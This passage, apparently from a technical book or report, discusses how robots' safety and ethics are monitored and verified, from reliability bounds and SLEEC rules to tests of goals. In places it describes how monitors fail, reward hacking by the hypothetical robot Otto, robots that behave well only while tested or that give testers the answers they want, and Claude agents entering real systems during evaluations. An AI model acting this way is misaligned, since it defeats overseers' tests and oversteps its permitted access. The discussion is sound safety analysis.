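rate of missed failures ≤ *M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B1</sub>

*F*<sub>A</sub> is the rate at which the controller violates the safety property, *P*<sub>B1</sub> is the probability that the monitor is capable of missing a violation, and *M*<sub>1</sub> is the rate of missed failures due to parts that the controller and monitor share. If the controller violates the property once in 1,000 hours and *P*<sub>B1</sub> is one in 1,000, the product of *F*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B1</sub> is one missed failure in a million hours.

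If the controller and the monitor share a laser scanner that fails to register something dangerous, such as a glass door, once in 100,000 hours, the bound becomes 11 missed failures in a million hours. Ten of these come from the scanner, so proving the monitor's code correct would remove only one. Adding a separate sensor of a different type, such as a bumper switch, would reduce the bound much more. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in which software mishandled false spikes in sensor data. That software had no independently designed backup, so the duplication elsewhere in the aircraft did not help.

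A monitor also brings a new risk, that of intervening without need. The corresponding bound is

rate of needless interventions ≤ *M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>B2</sub> × *P*<sub>B2</sub>

where *P*<sub>B2</sub> is the probability that the monitor is capable of a false alarm, *F*<sub>B2</sub> is how often it would raise one if so, and *M*<sub>2</sub> again covers shared parts. The controller's reliability does not appear here. A good controller rarely gives the monitor a violation to miss, but every uneventful hour is another chance for a false alarm. If false alarms are dangerous, engineers may therefore need *P*<sub>B2</sub> to be as low as one in a million. Tests that show *F*<sub>B2</sub> to be small can relax this to about one in 1,000.

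To compare designs, Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the severity of that kind of failure and add the results. For the A340, a false alarm would have meant a few minutes of routine checks for the pilots, so a modest claim about the monitor would have been enough. For flight 903, a false alarm had serious consequences, and they conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution.

Everything so far depends on the monitor being simple enough to be perfect. A monitor that only compares a distance with a limit is simple enough. One that simulates a recovery many times a second over a stored map is harder to defend as perfect, although it intervenes needlessly less often. Statistical detectors are known to miss some failures, so they cannot be considered perfect. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, therefore treat a detector of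 unusual camera images as one uncertain input to the estimated probability that a taxiing aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. For such a monitor *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1, so the Littlewood–Rushby bound is no better than for the controller alone. The detector may still prevent many accidents, but to show this, engineers would have to measure how often it and the controller fail together.

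The fallback must also work. Over five years, Henry's brakes must respond to about 18 controller failures. If they fail independently once in 100 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 17 per cent. Treating the uses as independent is correct here because a worn brake may hold one day and slip the next. To keep this chance below 1 per cent, the brakes may fail no more than once in about 1,800 uses. A design flaw in the fallback, like one in the monitor, could cause a failure every time the same situation arose.

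### Evidence for each number

Each number in these calculations needs its own kind of evidence.

| Number | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's failures per demand | Random tests that match real operation | Down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the monitor is imperfect | Proof against the safety property, inspection, tests without a single failure | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
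| Shared causes | Analysis of common sensors, power supplies and assumptions | 1 in 100,000 is a usual limit |
| Fallback's failures per use | Repeated trials, including some with faults introduced on purpose | Depends on the number of trials |
| Chance that the rule misses something | Incident reports, trials with users, outside review | A judgement |

The controller's figure is the easiest to obtain. To be 95 per cent confident that Henry fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a person, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 300 days of normal operation. The encounters must be as varied as those Henry will meet later, and someone has to judge reliably whether Henry behaved correctly in each. Showing that the brakes fail less than once in 1,800 uses would take about 5,400 successful stops, which a test rig could complete in days.

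Littlewood and Rushby consider the range for the monitor credible after thorough verification, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. In their view, a single failure in the monitor's final tests disproves the claim that it is perfect, and engineers must then replace the whole component instead of patching it. A proof may contain an error or start from a wrong formal description of the property. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

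Aircraft software provides some indirect evidence. Under DO-178B, a set of certification guidelines, the most critical software has to meet 66 objectives, most of which concern correctness. At the time of Rushby's talk, no airliner had crashed because of its software. Rushby offers two explanations and does not know which is true. The guidelines may produce software with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being imperfect. Alternatively, since there have been several incidents, they may achieve only one in 10,000, with the rest of the safety coming from extensive flight testing for which manufacturers take no formal credit. If the second explanation is right, certifying a robot's monitor under the guidelines without comparable testing would give less assurance than the airliner record suggests.

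Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to give probabilities for design faults, and think that demanding them wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these critics want better methods of assurance, but cannot argue that one method is better than another without saying how likely accidents are under each. This reply is strongest for the controller and the brakes, which engineers can test thousands of times.

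Assurance is weakest on whether the rule misses something. A proof takes the rule as given, so it can't reveal what the rule leaves out, and neither can tests that check only whether Henry follows the rule. Incident reports and trials with residents can expose particular gaps, but a year without a new gap may only mean that the situation that would expose one has not yet come up.

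## Enforcing ethical rules while a robot operates

A care robot can obey every speed and distance limit and still show a patient's medical data to the wrong visitor. To prevent this, researchers have added ethical layers, modelled on safety monitors, to robots. Almost all of this work has stayed in laboratories. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who built one of the first such robots, wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that there were still none in the real world.

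### Vetoing actions

Ronald Arkin, another roboticist, made the earliest practical proposal, an *ethical governor* for military robots. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the governor evaluates each plan before the robot carries it out and prohibits any that violates an encoded ethical constraint. Arkin took these constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot held fire by default and could fire only if it had an obligation to do so and no constraint forbade it. Arkin did not test the governor on real robots.

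Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues applied a similar idea to learned policies in 2021. Their *normative supervisor* sits between a reinforcement-learning agent and its surroundings and works out which available actions comply with a set of norms. The researchers write the norms in a logic of obligations and permissions in which a specific rule can override a general one. If no action complies, the supervisor picks the one that violates the norms least. Engineers can change the norms without retraining the agent. In one test, an agent played Pac-Man, which rewards eating ghosts, under a norm against eating them. The supervisor checks only the next action, whereas a shield computed from a game-theoretic model accounts for later steps, so the agent could enter a corridor with a ghost at each end and have no compliant way out.

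A veto also can't protect someone from a danger the robot isn't causing. Suppose a resident is walking towards the stairs, and Henry's navigation software proposes either continuing to reception or waiting. Neither action injures anyone, so the veto allows both, and the resident falls. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues conclude that an ethical layer must be able to propose actions itself.

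### Simulating the consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that could act to prevent harm. An extra layer, the *consequence engine*, simulates the robot and the people around it for each action the robot could take next, then scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The paper's example is a person walking towards a hole.

| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
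|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves ahead right and causes a slow collision, a move that an ordinary distance monitor would have blocked.

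This approach suits consequentialist ethics. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that a simulation can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

In the experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for the people, and the hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each over the next ten seconds. When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot intercepted and deflected it in every run.

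The researchers then sent two "people" towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved both of them 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times. Winfield explains that the robot could change its decision every half second, so it often dithered between the two. In one run it could easily have reached one of them but lost both. The robot did as well as it did only because small differences in starting positions and times sometimes made the engine detect one danger before the other, which settled the choice.

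Winfield and colleagues deliberately did not add a rule for choosing between the two people, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide whose life counts for more, but a weaker one for letting the robot keep switching between them. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result, which in effect latches the decision, would favour neither person and would probably have saved someone in most runs.

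The robot also relied on an external camera system to track everyone's position, a laptop to run the simulation, and researchers to program the location of the hole in advance. The engine assumed that people walk in straight lines, but its frequent updates corrected for small deviations.

### Proving that the layer keeps to its priorities

The 2014 robot combined its goal and the dangers into a weighted sum. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote this as an explicit order of priorities so that they could verify the engine. The new version keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the robot. A separate program picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

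Researchers model-checked a system for enforcing a robot's ethical rules on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in.

They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The first person never fell, but the second did with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot always moved first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and could not reach the second person in time from there. The property about rescues therefore held even though the robot usually failed to save the second person.

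The researchers also checked the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 combinations. The model checker confirmed that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. The proof covers only predicted outcomes, so if the simulation is wrong, a correct engine can still choose a harmful action.

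The scores can also cause a problem that this proof would not reveal. The engine adds up the scores of all the humans affected. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, the robot would bump into two people, scoring 8, to keep one person from falling, but it would let that person fall rather than bump into three, which scores 12. This case never arose in the model checking because each abstract action could cause at most one human collision.

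Dennis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Because the engine always puts human safety before the robot's, engineers cannot tell the robot to come slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction. The engine also rates a given outcome as equally bad in every context. It simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect when an action will leave the robot with only bad options.

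Bremner and colleagues later built a layer that creates its own options. If every task proposed by the controller would leave a person in danger, a planner adds three points on the person's path where the robot could intercept them. The researchers tested the layer with Asimov's laws of robotics, from science fiction, because they were familiar, and did not recommend them as an ethics for real robots. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot was ordered to walk to a dangerous object while a second robot, playing the human, was also heading there. The first robot blocked the second robot's path and then obeyed the order.

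The researchers verified each of Asimov's laws in under a minute when the robot had to choose between two tasks, but with three tasks they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about how tasks compare, for example that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Each law still took between 64 and 77 hours to verify. A monitor could check such assumptions while the robot operates, as with the assumptions behind the cruise-control proof.

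### Turning an ethical robot into a harmful one

A layer that can compute how to help someone can also compute how to harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots in a guessing game. One robot played a human who had to choose between two buttons, only one of which was correct. The other played an assistant that had been given the answer and could walk to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

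For each option, the assistant predicted where it and the human would end up. It then calculated how desirable the result was for the human, *q*<sub>h</sub>, and for itself, *q*<sub>e</sub>. The formulas in the paper's first version (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) show that a single line of code determined how the assistant used these numbers.

| Value the assistant maximises | Resulting behaviour |
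|---|---|
| *q*<sub>h</sub> | Points to the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| *q*<sub>e</sub> | Walks to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| −*q*<sub>h</sub> | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

A simple stopping rule carries less of this risk. Deleting the nuclear inspection robot's five-centimetre rule makes the robot more dangerous, but does not give it a way to work out what would hurt people most.

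Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers and badly chosen settings, but most of all about hackers, who might alter the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They accept that hackers can also attack cars without an ethical layer, but argue that explicit ethics concentrates a car's behaviour in a few rules, which makes the car easier to turn into a weapon. They conclude that there are serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

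The robot could authenticate its rules with a secure server as a defence. If this fails, the 2016 version of the paper would have the robot shut down, while the 2018 version would have it carry on without its ethical layer. Carrying on keeps a car from stopping in traffic because of a lost connection, but it would also let an attacker remove the ethical layer just by blocking the connection.

### Rules with exceptions

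Whether a robot should wake a patient for lunch depends on more than a danger score. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use SLEEC rules for such cases. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule gives a default response, which may have exceptions:

IF *condition* THEN *response*
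UNLESS *condition* IN WHICH CASE *another response*

A rule can also be limited to a certain setting, such as mealtimes. A response can have a delay, or a deadline with a backup response if the robot misses it.

The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Rule S2 applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a one-minute rest. There are three exceptions:

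1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them to continue.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to proceed.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells the patient that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones apply too. For a patient who is not exercising, the rule therefore works like this:

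| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient how to proceed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

The first two rows include patients with physical problems. If a patient completes every repetition and then has a sharp pain in the knee, S2 requires the robot to show the next exercise. If the pain made the patient stop early, S2 requires the robot to encourage the patient first.

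The researchers chose this order so that the robot would distinguish a lack of motivation from a real physical problem and avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They say that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems, outside the SLEEC rules. But then the patient's safety depends on software that the ethical layer does not check. A separate rule requiring the robot to alert a nurse about any physical problem would be safer, but it would cause more interruptions.

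Rule S5, for mealtimes, has a similar gap. Its last exception requires the robot to alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but it applies only when the patient is in REM sleep. If a patient at the same risk is awake but not ready to eat, the rule requires only a reminder.

### The enforcement loop and its tests

De Sanctis and colleagues call their system SLEEC@run.time. During a training session, it works as follows.

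1. The monitor reads the robot's sensors and the patient's smartwatch, and turns the data into conditions that are either true or false, such as "did fewer repetitions than expected".
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs an executable model of the rules, which returns the robot's current obligations.
3. The executor translates each obligation into tasks. "Encourage the patient", for example, might become a spoken message.
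4. The robot's own software carries out these tasks ahead of anything else it had planned, once it can safely interrupt what it is doing.

The researchers tested the system on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it returned the correct obligation every time. The test program supplied the conditions directly, without real sensors, and the expected answers came from the same rules the system uses. The result is good evidence that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but the tests did not check whether the robot can recognise a tired patient.

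Enforcement took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, a delay that hardly matters when the response is a spoken message. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that. In further tests with 110 artificial rule sets, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a rule set about the size of the largest published one in the comparison (39 rules).

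The team also demonstrated S2 on a real humanoid robot. The prototype did not yet support time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest in S2 or the five-minute deadline for waking a patient in S5.

Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews and generally found them correct. They also suggested changes, which the researchers worked into the rules between interviews. One suggestion led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The reviewers disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data from someone if the patient has not consented. Two saw this as respect for the patient's autonomy, while one saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers agreed with the legal view.

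All four reviewers worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. They were well qualified to find errors in the logic, but a nurse might have been more likely to object that a patient in pain could receive encouragement first.

### Conditions that no sensor measures

One of the mealtime rules lets the robot serve a different meal, still within the diet, if the patient is "particularly distressed". The smartwatch measures heart rate, activity and glucose trends. A fast heartbeat may mean that the patient is distressed or has just exercised. Consent is at least as hard to detect, because a microphone can pick up the word "yes" but not whether a confused patient understood the question.

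In practice, engineers replace such conditions with something a sensor can measure. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm if nobody is nearby and fly home if somebody is. If somebody is nearby but the temperature is above 35 degrees Celsius, which counts as a sign of fire, the drone doesn't have to do either. On a very hot day without a fire, it would therefore not have to leave people alone.

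Errors also add up when a response depends on several conditions. Under S2, the robot alerts a nurse only if the monitor judges all four conditions true. If the monitor gets each one right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only about 81 per cent of the time. The robot would then fail to alert the nurse in almost one in five cases where the rule requires it.

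### Conflicts, and wrongs on both sides

The SLEEC tools can check for contradictory obligations, such as opening and closing a door at the same time, but engineers have to state which obligations conflict. Rules can also conflict in purpose without imposing contradictory obligations at the same moment. For example, one rule stops the robot from encouraging a tired patient who prefers to exercise in silence, but it applies only while the patient is exercising. If the same patient stops early, rule S2 requires the robot to encourage them.

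Engineers handle conflicts by adding exceptions. They work out a default for each of the robot's capabilities, look for cases in which it would be wrong, and add an exception or another rule for each. They repeat this with experts and stakeholders until no new concerns come up. This process makes the trade-offs visible. De Sanctis and colleagues list the principles that each part of a rule supports and those it sacrifices. For example, refusing food between meals protects the patient's health but sacrifices autonomy and dignity.

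The method works only for cases that someone has thought of. De Sanctis and colleagues define a state as ethically respectful if it triggers no rule, provided that the rules are complete. The enforcer can't check whether they are complete, so it can't distinguish a situation that nobody thought of from an ethically respectful one.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe default either. Suppose a patient insists on closing the door for privacy, but the room is dangerously warm for exercise. The rules require the robot to close the door, hold off on the session and alert a nurse. This is sensible, but the patient misses some exercise, and the response works only if a nurse is available.

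When every option breaks a rule, engineers can have the robot choose the least serious violation. Dennis and colleagues describe an earlier proof that a simulated agent never carried out a plan it knew to be unethical unless it had no ethical alternative, in which case it chose the least unethical plan. Someone still has to rank the violations beforehand. If two options rank equally, as with the two "people" heading for the hole, the ranking doesn't determine which one the robot should choose.

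### Choosing among permitted actions

Even when a robot's ethical rules don't conflict, they may leave it several options. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Filippone and colleagues (2026) call the choice between these options *soft ethics*, a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Hard ethics* covers the fixed limits set by law, regulation and safety.

One example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules limit where it may fly. Within those limits, more frequent flights provide better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on nearby residents' privacy. Conservationists and residents may reasonably disagree about how often it should fly, and the right frequency may change with the seasons.

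A monitor can check that the drone stays within the hard limits, but there is no violation to detect when the drone chooses between two lawful routes. Autili and colleagues argue that the drone should instead find out what people want, keep that information current, and negotiate between their preferences during operation. Designers would specify how the negotiation works and leave the outcome open. The system would also record the reasons for each decision so that others could review it.

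This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the system it describes. It leaves open who should take part in the negotiation, how to represent people who can't, and how to stop someone from manipulating the feedback. The negotiation must also reach a result in time.

SLEEC rules deal with part of this problem. According to the paper on the firefighting drone, they express socially recognised norms rather than individual users' preferences. A rule can still account for a preference, such as a patient's wish for silence, if the rule's writers anticipated it.

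### Who may change the rules

De Sanctis and colleagues address many of these difficulties by making the rules easy to replace. If nurses find that rule S2 makes the robot encourage patients who are in pain, engineers can write a new version and upload it while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software.

Vanderelst and Winfield recommend nearly the opposite. They want robots to have no adjustable ethics settings, with rules that neither users nor support engineers can access. An upload channel is the kind of opening they fear, since anyone who gained control of it could replace the rules for every robot it serves. Fixed rules avoid that danger, but any mistakes in them can't be corrected.

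A care home would probably need to be able to change its robots' ethical rules, because they are hard to get right the first time. It could reduce the risk of allowing changes by requiring two people to approve each one and having each robot reject any rule set that lacks both people's digital signatures. Engineers would also have to repeat the formal checks on every new version, because an exception added for one patient can change what the robot does for another.

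## What monitoring can show about a system's goals

A care home that approves and checks every rule learns only whether its robots follow the rules. It may also want to know the robots' goals, because these determine what the robots do where no rule applies. A robot's goal here means the outcome its choices favour across all situations, including those it has not met yet.

### Two goals and one trace

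Suppose the home has two robots, Iris and Otto, that bring residents their medicines. Each robot looks for the resident, opens a drawer, and waits for someone to tap its screen to confirm the delivery. Iris's goal is to get each medicine to the person named on the label. Otto learned the job from rewards for confirmed deliveries, and its goal is to collect taps.

On most days these goals lead to the same actions, because the resident who takes the medicine also taps the screen.

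| Situation | Iris | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| The resident is in the room | Hands over the medicine and gets the tap | Hands over the medicine and gets the tap |
| The resident is alone and asleep | Comes back later | Comes back later |
| The resident is in the garden and a roommate is in the room | Goes to the garden | Opens the drawer for the roommate and gets the tap |

Monitoring only the traces can't distinguish the robots until the roommate situation comes up. If that happens once in 500 deliveries, a trial of 300 deliveries has a 55 per cent chance of missing it. The home would need about 1,500 deliveries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Staff could stage the situation on the first morning, but only if they suspected the difference and thought to test for it.

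The problem can be stated exactly in reinforcement learning, where a reward function represents the goal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Some of these functions differ harmlessly, as when one doubles every reward in another, but others lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

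### What a rule on actions can stop

A rule can prevent harm even when no one knows the system's goal. Suppose a safety filter keeps the drawer shut until the robot has scanned a wristband that matches the label. Otto then can't open the drawer for a roommate while the resident is in the garden. The same rule protects residents if a software fault makes Iris misread a name.

But the rule does not change Otto's goal. If the resident is asleep and the roommate is awake, Otto could scan the sleeping resident's wristband, open the drawer and let the roommate tap the screen. Engineers can add a rule for sleeping residents, and perhaps others. The better a robot is at finding ways to reach its goal, the more likely it is to find one that the rules still allow.

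A system can cause harm even when each of its steps is permitted. Suppose Otto also chooses the order of its rounds. It always visits the residents near the lift first because they are the quickest to reach, so a resident at the far end of the corridor gets the eight o'clock tablets at ten every day. No single trip breaks a rule. A monitor that records earlier events could enforce a limit on lateness, but only if someone had specified that limit, and there are far more harmful combinations of steps than harmful individual steps.

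Some harm is delayed. If late tablets let a resident's blood pressure rise and the resident has a stroke six months later, the stroke won't appear in the trace of any delivery. Engineers would have to monitor something they can measure at the time, such as lateness, and they would already need to know that lateness is dangerous.

### Writing the goal into the program

If the home can't work out a robot's goal from its behaviour, it could buy a robot whose goal is written down. Fisher and Louise Dennis, who have worked together on verifying robots for many years, want engineers to put a robot's high-level decisions into a separate program called a rational agent. The program contains explicit lists of

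- *beliefs*, the information the agent has, which may be wrong,
- *goals*, the outcomes it wants in the long run,
- *intentions*, the goals it is actively pursuing,
- *plans*, which state what to do given certain beliefs and goals.

Image classifiers, route planners and other complex components remain, but they only supply beliefs and carry out commands. If Iris and Otto were built this way, an engineer could see the difference between them by reading their lists of goals.

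A model checker can then run the agent's program against every combination of incoming facts. In an example of Dennis's, an agent has two plans: to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and to follow a path if it believes there is one. Two facts give four cases. If the programmer has ranked the plans wrongly, the agent will follow the path even when it also believes there is an obstacle, and the model checker will find this case. The errors this method finds are typically mistakes about what to do when several things happen at once. The number of cases stays manageable because the agent reasons about true-or-false facts and leaves the raw sensor data to other components.

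The researchers applied the method to vehicle platoons, in which cars follow closely behind a lead vehicle driven by a human. An agent in each car handles joining and leaving the platoon. They proved that if a car has the goal of joining but never believes that the leader has confirmed, it never starts to join. This property connects a goal and a belief to an action, so a monitor that observed only the car's movements could not check it.

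The belief might still be false, or the leader might confirm too early. The researchers used a second tool and a timed model of the vehicles and their messages to prove that whenever a car receives an agreement to join, the car ahead of it has already increased its gap. Each proof simplified the parts that the other covered in detail, and a further proof showed that the results could be combined. Together they imply that no car starts joining before there is room. The proofs depend on assumptions about the surroundings, and a monitor can check those assumptions, as in the cruise-control example.

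Many of today's robots, however, have no such readable part. A neural network that turns camera images into arm movements does not contain a list of goals. Engineers can put a rational agent above it, so that the agent decides which towel to fold and the network decides how. This works if somebody can write the agent's plans, but not where engineers chose a learned system because nobody could. A language model that plans a robot's day makes the decisions that Fisher and Dennis want to keep in a readable program. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like a list of beliefs and intentions, but no proof connects it to what the model does next.

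### Why no module can vouch for every robot

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) proved in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* that no deterministic module that reads robots' programs can feasibly determine, for every robot, whether that robot will always follow a given rule.

A robot with unlimited memory could follow a rule while it works through an unrelated computation, a hundred steps in each cycle, and start breaking the rule if the computation ever finishes. Determining whether this robot always complies requires determining whether the computation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every computation.

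Real robots have limited memory, so the main theorem uses a different argument. It concerns a robot that is about to send another robot a message, such as an instruction to turn left, and makes these assumptions:

- The sender can read the other robot's program, internal state and situation.
- In certain listed situations, the message depends only on that information and the sender's program, and not on the sender's own state.
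- In at least one of these situations, one possible message would comply with the rule and another would break it, whoever sends them.
- Engineers can combine parts of existing programs into new ones.
- The module always answers yes or no, and is small enough to run on a robot.

If such a module exists, engineers can write a program, here called Contrary, that uses the module against itself. When a Contrary robot is about to message some robot B in one of these situations, and B's program is no longer than Contrary, the Contrary robot does the following.

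1. It asks the module whether a robot running B's program would comply with the rule when messaging B.
2. If the module answers yes, it sends the message that breaks the rule.
3. If the module answers no, it sends the message that complies.

When a Contrary robot messages B, and B's program is also Contrary, the question for the module is whether a Contrary robot complies when messaging another Contrary robot, which is the case at hand. If the module answers yes, the robot breaks the rule, and if it answers no, the robot complies, so the module is wrong either way. An outside observer who consults the module gets the same wrong answer, because the module is deterministic and the sender's own state makes no difference.

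The theorem shows that every such module fails on some robot, but that robot may be a strange one built to defeat the module. It does not show that any particular care robot is impossible to check. The argument also doesn't apply to a module that may answer "don't know" or to one that accepts only a limited class of programs. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest the second option, and Fisher and Dennis's method uses it. The proof also assumes that the robot can run the module, so a module that its owners keep off their robots might never have to check the program that defeats it.

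The theorem does not rule out catching or blocking a single violation. The module has to predict which message the robot will choose, but a gate between the robot and its transmitter can wait for the choice, check the message against the rule and block it if it breaks the rule. Contrary cannot make the gate's answer false by consulting it, because the answer is about the message and stays true whatever the robot does next.

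Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann do not make this distinction. They conclude that observers cannot rely on an "ethical governor", by which they mean a module that verifies that robots' interactions are always ethical. In a second paper, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) extend the conclusion to governors that keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates, and cite Arkin's design. This goes further than their proofs support, because Arkin's governor vetoes one plan at a time and does not have to predict everything the robot will ever do.

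The second paper also covers testers who interact with a robot for a limited time and then give a verdict. A robot that can read the verdict can make either one wrong by behaving well throughout the test, then breaking the rule if it passes and following it forever if it fails. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that designers need methods that make a robot correct by construction. The argument is also a reason to keep monitoring a robot after it has passed its tests, because a monitor that never stops does not have to give a final verdict and can still catch the violation that the testers could not foresee.

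### Testing goals with a few questions

Brown and colleagues try to test goals more directly, using what they call a kind of "driver's test". They assume that a robot's goal is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation. The weights for Iris and Otto might be as follows.

| Feature | Iris's weight | Otto's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The named resident gets the medicine | 10 | 0 |
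| Someone taps the screen | 0 | 10 |
| Each extra minute | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the resident is in the garden, three minutes away, and a tester asks each robot whether it would rather go there or accept the roommate's tap. The garden scores 10 − 3 = 7 under both robots' weights, but the roommate's tap scores 0 under Iris's and 10 under Otto's. If both robots answer according to their weights, Iris will choose the garden and Otto the roommate, so one question reveals a difference that a trial of 300 deliveries would probably miss.

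To build a complete test, a program goes through every state and compares each action that is best by the human's weights with each one that is not. It calculates how much of each feature the robot can expect to collect after either action, counting later amounts for less, and subtracts one list from the other. If *d* is the resulting list of differences and *w*′ is the robot's list of weights, the robot passes when

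*w*′ · *d* > 0

for every such pair, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Brown and colleagues prove that any policy that is best for a robot that passes is also best for the human. For the garden question, *d* is (1, 0, 3), which gives 7 for Iris and −3 for Otto.

Most of these comparisons are redundant, so the test can be very short. In one example, a robot crosses a grid where the human's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and prefers ordinary squares to water.

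People can rarely write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's choices between pairs of routes in a driving simulator. When a simulated person made the choices, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. In a small pilot with real people's choices, the test was right 72 per cent of the time.

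The guarantee holds only if the robot always chooses the action that maximises its reward, and if that reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot shares with the human. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, although the features can be complicated and a neural network can learn them. If Otto has no feature for whether the named resident gets the medicine, we cannot tell from its weights for taps and minutes how it would act if it learned to recognise residents.

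The tester must also be able to ask about rewards or preferences. If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might choose differently the next time. The answers must also come from the same goal that drives the robot's behaviour. If Otto had learned that testers like to hear "the garden", it could give that answer and still go to the roommate.

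The guarantee normally covers one environment. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests could cover infinitely many environments with the same states and the same human reward. Their result holds only for an idealised tester who can build any test environment and read the robot's entire policy in it, and a care home could do neither.

### AI agents that mistook real systems for a simulation

AI agents built on language models can answer questions about their goals and often explain each step as they go. Four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show why those explanations need checking. Each model had to break into a practice computer and find hidden data as a security exercise. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection, and the models entered real organisations' systems.

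Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three of these cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, mainly because the models had mostly described their targets as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models said.

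Researchers restarted the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence they saw, and watched what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 had originally gone into a real company's system. In reruns without changes, it kept accessing that system 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67 per cent), but a notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour apparently depended on whether it thought it had permission.

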